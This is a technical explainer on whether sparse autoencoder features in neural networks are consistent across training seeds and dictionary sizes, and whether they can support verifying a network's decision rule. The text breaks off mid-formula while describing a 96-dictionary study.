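# Whether sparse dictionary features are stable enough to identify what governs a neural network's decision

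## What a sparse dictionary is and what an inspector wants from it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a short list of entries from a large dictionary. People can often attach a meaning to an entry, such as "this text is in Korean" or "this is a percentage". If the entries match what the network computes with, an inspector could use the dictionary to find out why the network made a decision, and perhaps to predict later ones.

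Anyone who claims to have found the feature behind a decision is making a claim about the network they inspected. That claim is worth little if a second SAE, trained the same way on the same network, would have led them to a different feature.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token at each layer. Each of these vectors is called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so each activation there has 512 numbers, one per neuron.

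Reading such a list neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and you learn rather little from knowing that one is active.

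The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference, where one active feature also registers weakly as several others. If most features are inactive most of the time, the total interference is usually small, and a nonlinear step can filter it out.

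Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to check. They generated artificial features, each equal to zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network then had to squeeze the features into fewer dimensions and recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

With two dimensions and five features that were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it kept more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. The network did not keep extra features without the ReLU, the function that replaces negative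 numbers with zero.

The toy result is solid because Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and so knew the right answer. Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, and they said it was very unclear how much of the result would carry over to one. A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. Reserving the neuron for one feature gives an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. Letting it respond to two lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

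### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right. Then an activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, and the job is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning to take activations apart and put them back together. In the notation of *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

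and a common training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned baseline $b_{\text{dec}}$ and scores the result against each of the $m$ rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, where $m$ is usually far larger than $d$. The sparsifier $\sigma$ sets nearly all the scores to zero, which leaves the code $z$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry $z_i$ by column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in activation space, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each encoder row and its matching decoder column form a latent, and the $m$ decoder columns are the dictionary.

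The loss has two terms. The first measures reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that an SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder column. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each column at 1.

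SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty to push most of the others there too.
- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up, keeps the $k$ largest scores for each activation, sets the rest to zero and needs no sparsity penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, gives every latent its own learned threshold, sets scores below it to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their sum.

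Researchers moved away from the ReLU version because of shrinkage. For a single latent whose correct value is $a$, training minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty makes the SAE understate the activation of every feature it finds. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this.

Some of these dictionaries are very large. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations, with 512 to 131,072 latents for the same 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the network adds its output. When they replaced the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on the more common measure, where a score of zero means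 the reconstruction does as much damage as removing the activation entirely. Gao and colleagues point out that removing the activation does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes each activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and the error term $e$ is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. The network still uses $e$, but no dictionary entry describes it.

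Two properties of the training loss affect what an inspector can do with the dictionary. First, the loss does not include the network's output. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check. But it also means that training does not steer the dictionary towards the features that drive a particular decision. Second, a low loss does not guarantee a meaningful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited size with one active latent per activation could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for every point in the space, and nobody would learn anything from it.

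### Latents, features and the hope of a complete list

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, distinguish latents from features. A latent is a part of the SAE, a row and a column of numbers that an inspector can read directly. A feature is the concept the latent may stand for. The inspector wants to know about features but has to infer them from latents, and that inference can be wrong. For example, an SAE can have a latent that is active on low offers without the network having a low-offer feature. The inference is harder because "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any.

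Elhage and colleagues argued that if researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they could make statements that begin with "no feature in this model". Later accounts tend to omit their qualification that the absence of a "deceptive behaviour" feature is probably the wrong thing to look for, because a model that represents the world will have to represent deception as well. The useful statement would be that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, which are chains of connected features that carry out a computation.

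In *Interpretability Dreams*, the best-known statement of this hope, Olah (2023) wrote that safety researchers want to make claims like "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, but a claim with "never" in it concerns the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the training data. Olah thought a complete set of features might let researchers make claims about all of a model's behaviour at once. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and gave it a significant chance of failing.

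But the hope seems to assume, as Paulo and Belrose argue, that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. According to Leask and colleagues, such a decomposition would have to be unique, complete, and made of parts that do not break down further. There is reason to doubt all of this, since Paulo and Belrose found that retraining an SAE from another random seed changes many of its features, and Leask and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size also changes them.

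An inspector might reply that she needs only the one feature behind a particular decision, not the whole list. Whether this narrower aim avoids the problem depends on what she has to vouch for.

### Commitments that others can check

Game theory gives a reason to want this kind of inspection. An agent can gain by committing itself to a course of action, provided that the others can see the commitment. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* cites as an extreme example a result about the prisoner's dilemma from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical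 to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". Both then cooperate, and neither has a reason to switch, because the other's program would defect against any different program and leave the player who switched with at most the payoff for mutual defection. Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs that read each other can sustain every outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

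The trick depends on an exact match of text. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria extremely fragile, because two programs that differ in a trivial detail will defect on each other. One fix is for each program to try to prove that the other will cooperate, but Cooper and colleagues warn that this may be difficult or impossible when the other program is a large neural network. Another is to run the other program, which works even when nobody can read it. But a run shows only how the program behaves in that case, and a commitment usually covers a whole class of cases.

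The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that people write ordinary software as source code and then compile it. Training produces a network's parameters directly from an objective, with nothing like source code in between. An inspector therefore has no text to read and must work from a few billion numbers.

In an invented example, two parties have 100 coins to divide. One proposes a split in ordinary written language, and a bargaining network accepts or rejects it on behalf of the other. If the network rejects the offer, neither party gets anything. The network's owner says it rejects every offer below 40 percent.

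A proposer who believes the announcement will offer 40 and keep 60, because a lower offer earns nothing, while one who doesn't might offer 5, reasoning that a sensible network would accept 5 coins over nothing. The owner therefore gains 35 coins by being believed, whether or not the announcement is true, so the proposer has good reason to send an inspector.

If the network were a program with the line "if offer < 40, reject", the inspector could read that line and check that nothing else in the program interferes with it. Instead, she can run the network on as many offers as she likes and train an SAE on its activations. Suppose she finds a latent that is active when the offer is low and inactive when it is fair. To use that latent as grounds for vouching for the commitment, she has to show four things.

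1. The feature does not depend on the training run. Another SAE, started from another seed, should also contain a latent for low offers. If it doesn't, the inspector can't tell whether the second SAE missed something real or the first one carved up the activations in an arbitrary way that happened to look meaningful.

2. The feature covers all the relevant cases. An offer of 35 percent can arrive as "you get 35", as "I keep 65", as "a bit over a third for you", or in Portuguese. A latent that is active on the first two wordings and inactive on the others stands for something narrower than "offer below 40 percent", and a commitment with holes in it is what a clever proposer will look for.

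3. The feature causes the decision. A latent can track low offers perfectly while the network decides by some other route. Olah has a good example from image recognition. A layer may contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but no detector for dog heads yet, and a simple classifier trained on that layer will still find a "dog head" signal, because the parts predict the whole so well. His moral is that people who go looking for evidence of a plausible hypothesis inside a network tend to find it, even when the hypothesis is wrong. An inspector looking for a low-offer feature is in just that position.

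4. Nothing else can override it. The latent may be stable, complete and causal on every offer the inspector tries, and the network may still accept 20 percent when the message mentions a deadline, or a threat, or some odd string of characters that no tester would think of typing.

The last requirement, that nothing else can override the low-offer latent, is a claim about everything else in the network. It covers all the other latents, the ones that a larger dictionary would have added, and the error term $e$, which has no entries to look up. The inspector had hoped to avoid this problem by asking about a single feature.

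## How to compare the features of two dictionaries

Suppose the inspector trains a second SAE on the same bargaining network, from another seed, and wants to know whether it also has a latent for low offers. She can't look it up by number, because latent 4,071 in one dictionary has no relation to latent 4,071 in the other. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a trained SAE whose encoder rows are put in a random order and whose decoder columns are rearranged to match. It computes the same function as the original with the same latents, but a row-by-row comparison of the two would find almost nothing in common. So she has to pair up the latents before she can compare them.

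She also needs to know what else differs between the two training runs. Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed and gave both SAEs the same data in the same order. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same, but warns that a shared data order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. A shared seed can be more misleading. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a collection trained on the Gemma 2 language models, started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think another group's success in matching those SAEs across neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

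### Pairing the latents

The simplest method takes each latent in the first dictionary and finds its nearest neighbour in the second, the latent with the highest cosine similarity. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity. Several latents can have the same neighbour.

The alternative is a one-to-one matching, which pairs each latent with a different latent in the other dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose two dictionaries have two latents each. Latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.20 with B2. Both A1 and A2 are nearest to B1, so the nearest-neighbour average is 0.875. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.20. This lowers the average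 to 0.825.

The running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. The choice of method seems to matter little on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both methods, and that the share of latents with a good counterpart hardly changed.

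A nearest-neighbour search is enough for the inspector's question, because she wants to know whether the second dictionary has a low-offer latent, and it doesn't matter to her whether another latent has the same match. One-to-one matching is better for judging whole dictionaries, because it stops a dictionary full of near-copies from scoring well by matching them all to the same latent. But if the first dictionary has two copies of a direction and the second has one, the spare copy is matched to an unrelated latent and appears not to have been reproduced, although both dictionaries contain its feature. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore counts duplicates separately. It first excludes dead latents, which essentially never become active, and then groups decoder directions that are nearly the same.

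A researcher who only wants to know how many latents have a counterpart can choose the matching that maximizes that number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) does this by finding the largest number of one-to-one pairs whose cosine is at least some threshold. This number can be higher than the one obtained by running the Hungarian algorithm and then counting the pairs that meet the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the choice is between pairs at 0.99 and 0.60 and pairs at 0.75 and 0.75. The Hungarian algorithm takes the first option because its total is higher, even though only one of its pairs meets the threshold.

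All of these methods give each latent a single partner, which is wrong if the second SAE has split a latent in two. Suppose the first dictionary has one latent for low offers, and the second has one for low offers in English and another for low offers in Portuguese. One-to-one matching might pair the original with the English latent and leave the Portuguese one to be paired with something unrelated. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) instead uses optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared activation, and that weight can be divided among several counterparts. If English offers account for 80 percent of the original latent's weight, that share goes to the English latent and the rest to the Portuguese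 one. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for an idealised split considered on its own. In a full dictionary, the way one latent's weight is divided also depends on the other latents, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

### Directions and firing patterns

The cosines above could be between decoder columns, which give the direction a latent writes, or between encoder rows, which determine what it detects. Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm once on each. When both runs gave a latent the same partner, the cosines were mostly high. When the partners differed, both cosines were usually low. They count a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

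One can also ignore the directions and compare when the latents are active. For this the inspector runs both SAEs on the same text. If $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the values of two latents on token $t$ of that text, the firing similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues use is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two lists of values. It is 1 if the two values are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together.

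Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and firing similarity don't constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The English and Portuguese latents could write exactly the same direction but never be active on the same token, which gives a decoder similarity of 1 and a firing similarity of 0. Conversely, if every low offer in the sample also has a rude tone, a latent for the price and a latent for the tone could be active on exactly the same inputs but write perpendicular directions.

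When a latent splits, its parts can have low firing similarity with it even if they all write its direction. In the idealised case, a part that carries a share $s$ of the original latent's squared activation has a firing similarity of $\sqrt{s}$ with it. Four equal parts would each score 0.5, so none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Firing similarity also depends on the sample of text. If the sample has no Portuguese offers, the inspector can't tell whether two latents respond to them similarly. Decoder similarity has the advantage of needing no text, but the inspector must then assume that latents with similar directions also respond to similar inputs. Song and colleagues found that matched latents with similar decoder directions tend to be active about equally often in the two SAEs. This is only weak support for the assumption, because two latents can each be active on one token in a thousand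 and never on the same one.

Two other comparisons need more than the dictionaries. One is whether the SAEs assign similar codes to the same activation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this separately from the similarity of the dictionaries. The other is whether ablating each of the two latents changes the network's output in the same way.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

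Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. If you split a direction of length 1 into a part along its match and a part perpendicular to it, the first part has length 0.7 and accounts for 49 percent of the squared length. The perpendicular part accounts for the other 51 percent. That share falls to 19 percent at a cosine of 0.9 (26 degrees) and 4 percent at 0.98 (11 degrees).

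Two latents with a cosine of 0.7 can count as shared even though slightly more than half of one, by squared length, is perpendicular to the other. Matches also don't necessarily carry over from one pair of SAEs to the next. If a latent in the first SAE has a cosine of 0.7 with one in the second, and that one has a cosine of 0.7 with a latent in a third, the first and third latents can be perpendicular. An inspector with several SAEs should therefore compare every pair directly.

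The main argument for a threshold of 0.7 is that Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines in their first pair of SAEs formed two groups, one high and one low, so the exact value of a threshold between them matters little. In one of their examples, a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both latents respond to percentage signs. But latents can seem to mean the same thing at lower cosines too. Song and colleagues list a pair with a cosine between 0.336 and 0.580 in which both latents respond to the word "yellow". A threshold of 0.7 would not count these latents as shared.

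### One score for the whole dictionary

The Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) uses no threshold. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed it in a preprint, and a revised version appeared in the proceedings of the ACL conference in 2026. For two dictionaries with $m$ decoder columns each, $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and $b_1, \dots, b_m$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

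where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. In words, run the Hungarian algorithm on the decoder directions and average the cosines of the matched pairs, ignoring their signs. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, length and sign of their columns.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity is questionable for SAEs whose latents can't be negative, because opposite directions in them are different features. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored pairs of features in opposite directions. If two dictionaries each contained only one feature of such a pair, and not the same one, PW-MCC would count the two features as a perfect match.

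An average also hides how the similarity is distributed. Consider two pairs of dictionaries with ten latents each:

| | Cosines of the ten matched pairs | Average | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of dictionaries | six at 0.98, four at 0.45 | 0.768 | 60 percent |
| Second pair of dictionaries | ten at 0.768 | 0.768 | 100 percent |

In the first case, six latents reappear almost unchanged and four do not. In the second, every latent has rotated by 40 degrees. The share of latents above 0.7 is 100% in the second case, even though none of them has a close copy, and the average cosine doesn't distinguish the two cases. An inspector would much prefer the first case, provided that her low-offer latent is one of the six. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, avoids this problem by reporting the mean and median cosine together with the shares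 above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

This is also why the 30 percent overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B and the average of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues reached conflict less than they seem to. The first figure is the share of features above a threshold, the second is an average, and the studies used different SAEs.

### The case for measuring consistency

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that much work with SAEs already assumes this consistency. Researchers who label thousands of latents hope the labels will still be useful after the next training run, and those who steer a network or remove a bias through a latent assume that the latent is well defined. Song and colleagues also mention SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can't check the features against the text. In that case, a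 feature that appears in every run is at least unlikely to be an accident of one seed.

Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE features are a useful decomposition of activation space, not a universal list. Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is still more valuable if it is stable. They accept that exploratory work can do without stability, but want it measured before anyone, including the inspector, makes a claim about causes or safety.

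They also offer a theoretical reason to expect consistency from TopK SAEs. Suppose that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation. This is called the spark condition. A theorem by Hillar and Sommer then implies that if two dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a rich enough set of examples, they must be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their columns. The 2025 preprint used this to explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent. The 2026 version more cautiously treats a high PW-MCC on a real network as evidence, but not a guarantee, of approximate consistency.

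The caution is justified because the theorem's set of examples has $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ members. For 16,384 latents with 20 active at a time, that is about $10^{133}$ examples, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. A smaller set may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't establish that. The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

To test the score, Song and colleagues made artificial data from known features, so they could compare each dictionary with the true features as well as with other dictionaries. The simplest version had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and each SAE had as many latents as there were true features. TopK SAEs reached a similarity of 0.97 with the true features, and ReLU SAEs reached 0.63. For both types, the PW-MCC between runs followed this similarity during training and ended close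 to it.

PW-MCC fell below similarity to the true features when the dictionary had the wrong size. With 160 latents for 80 true features, similarity was 0.95 but PW-MCC was only 0.77, because each true feature had several good copies and different runs matched different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, similarity was 0.75 and PW-MCC was 0.60. A low PW-MCC can therefore mean that the SAE has too many latents or too few, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

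### Scores on language models

Song and colleagues then trained seven types of SAE on two language models, with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE type | How it limits the active latents | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | keeps $k$ per activation on average over a batch | 0.77 | 0.74 |
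| Gated | decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | trains nested dictionaries of increasing size | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU | penalises the sum of the latent values | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried six settings for each type and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M this was $k = 20$, the sparsest setting, so a user who needs a larger $k$ for better reconstruction may not reach 0.82. Dead latents also lower the score, and the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more of them on Pythia-160M, which explains part of their deficit. JumpReLU's increase from 0.49 to 0.74 between the two models is another reason not to treat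 the table as a fixed ranking.

Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. In the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the 33 most frequently active latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their matches, while the 127 rarest averaged 0.51. A latent for low offers might be common in a bargaining network, but one for low offers that come with a threat probably wouldn't be.

Song and colleagues also checked whether latents with similar directions have similar meanings. They had GPT-4.1 describe each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of two matched latents were. The ratings averaged 1.7 for pairs with cosines between 0.065 and 0.113, 4.1 for pairs between 0.336 and 0.580, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.580.

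This is decent evidence that a high cosine is meaningful. But each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group covers cosines from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83 percent of all pairs. The ratings therefore can't show whether pairs with a cosine of 0.7 agree as well as pairs at 0.95, which someone choosing a threshold would want to know.

### What chance alone produces

A score of 0 is not the right baseline, because a direction compared with thousands of random ones will be somewhat close to at least one of them. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The largest of $m$ such cosines is roughly

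$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

This gives about 0.16 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the sizes Song and colleagues used for Pythia-160M. Their TopK SAE scored 0.82 and their ReLU SAE scored 0.47, both far above 0.16. A match at 0.7 would be 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions will essentially never produce one.

Chance similarity is higher in low-dimensional tests. The formula overestimates it there, but a direct calculation gives a typical cosine of about 0.67 between a random direction in eight dimensions and the nearest of 16 others, ignoring signs. One-to-one matching lowers the average somewhat, but the ReLU SAE's 0.63 in the simplest artificial test may still be hardly better than chance. Song and colleagues report a similarity to the truth of 0.74 in an artificial test with 800 true features in 20 dimensions, where the chance level is again about 0.67. The TopK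 result of 0.97 is still well above chance.

The baseline can also be too low for a real network. The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all the dimensions, but a network's activations may vary mostly within far fewer. If the decoder directions stayed within 100 dimensions, the chance level for 16,384 latents would be nearly 0.4.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives the random baseline more exactly, to within 0.03 percent of simulated values, and uses it to follow SAEs during training. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs, or passes through the data. At that stage, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. The similarity of TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random baseline. On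 Pythia-410M, dictionaries of quite different sizes all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline when trained long enough.

The higher multiples of the baseline don't show that the larger model's dictionaries were more consistent. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the highest possible multiple is 3.3 with a baseline of 0.30, as in the arithmetic network, but more than 6 with a baseline of 0.16. Reporting the score and the baseline side by side is safer.

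*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same delay. With limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5 percent of the random baseline. Longer training makes the decoder directions more similar, but agreement in firing patterns and in function lags behind. Song and colleagues' Pythia-160M runs are consistent with this, since PW-MCC rose steadily during training and the BatchTopK SAEs were still improving at the end.

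So if the inspector stops training when the reconstruction error levels off, as is natural, most of the directions in her dictionary may depend on the seed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason not to judge a dictionary by its reconstruction error. On artificial data with known features, three types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 but recovered almost none of the features.

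A high similarity can also be misleading if the inspector measures it too early. Liu found that resampling, which restarts dead latents during training, raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity then fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling.

As an alternative to the random-direction baseline, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trains SAEs on a transformer that has random weights and has learned nothing. Because the SAEs are still trained, this baseline can reveal agreement that comes from the training procedure alone. Very few features were stable across seeds on the random network, whereas SAEs on the trained model had a large stable set. Yet the random network's latents could still score highly on an automatic test of how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. A description that fits the low-offer latent well therefore can't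 replace training the second SAE.

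## How much the features change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained that second SAE, and several more, on a small language model called Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and learned to reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP, the block of neurons inside one of the network's layers. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order, so only the seed differed.

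Two of these SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a network about 50 times larger, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30 percent. Both figures use the strict matching rule described earlier.

Many latents fail to match even under a looser rule. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, dropped the cosine requirement and checked only whether the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner. In a Pythia SAE with 131,072 latents, more than 30 percent failed this test. The post also gives 53 percent instead of 42 for what looks like the same 32,768-latent experiment, so the 42 percent figure is probably uncertain by about ten points.

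### Latents that never find a counterpart

Based on the 42 percent figure, Paulo and Belrose remarked in their preprint that close to 60 percent of learned features can depend on the seed. A latent missing from one other SAE might still appear in a third, so they trained nine SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35 percent of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

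That is far more than chance alone would produce. If every latent had the same 42 percent chance of appearing in each other SAE, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, from almost never to nearly every time, and the inspector can't take 42 percent as the chance that her own low-offer latent will reappear.

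The share of latents found in only one SAE falls slowly as one adds SAEs trained with different seeds to the comparison. Paulo and Belrose fitted curves to this decline, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained, although nine SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

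How often a latent is active is only a rough guide to whether it will reappear in another training run. The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest tended to have none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than latents that every SAE contained. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a better guide, based on three seeds and a still smaller network, Pythia-70M. A simple classifier can predict whether a feature is stable from six statistics that come from a single run and take little compute. The best single predictor is how crowded the latent's neighbourhood in the dictionary is. An inspector could use these predictions to choose between candidate latents, but a second training run is still the direct test of the one she intends to vouch for.

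### What the unmatched latents look like

Some of the unmatched latents seem interpretable enough that a researcher might pick them. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short description of each latent from 40 examples. They then gave the model the description and 200 passages, half of which activated the latent, and asked it to say which ones did. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average was 0.72. Latents that appeared in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored well.

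One latent in the first SAE responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the second SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responds to stray characters inside longer words. Another latent in the first SAE responds to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91. Its partner responds to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs because the first description scored well and the second badly, so the pairs aren't typical, but they show that a latent can be specific and easy to describe and still have no counterpart in the second SAE.

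Paulo and Belrose conclude from these results that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a universal list of features. The results show only that one dictionary is not the full list. A full list could still exist, with each SAE finding part of it. But if 35 percent of each dictionary's latents appear in no other dictionary, the nine dictionaries contain about 100,000 such latents, and assembling the full list by pooling runs would take many more runs.

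### Settings that change the overlap

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the overlap fell as the SAE's dictionary grew and as $k$, the number of active latents, increased, but rose with longer training. It was about the same across Pythia's middle layers, and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also reports that a smaller share of latents matched in larger dictionaries. Between two dictionaries of 512 latents, 91.8 percent had a match, compared with 87.0 percent for 4,096 latents and 54.5 percent for 32,768. The largest SAE also had 64 active latents, while the others had 32, so both the dictionary size and the number of active latents may have contributed to the last drop.

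The overlap between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, found that over 90 percent of latents reappeared between GPT-2 runs. One of these studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), describes its training runs as robust to a change of seed, although the seed determined both the text samples and the starting weights.

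### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

With only two SAEs, the inspector learns whether a latent reappeared once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. Each SAE saw a billion tokens, in the same order. They chose one SAE as the anchor and compared each of its latents with the other 95 dictionaries. For a latent with decoder direction $a_i$, the estimated reappearance probability is

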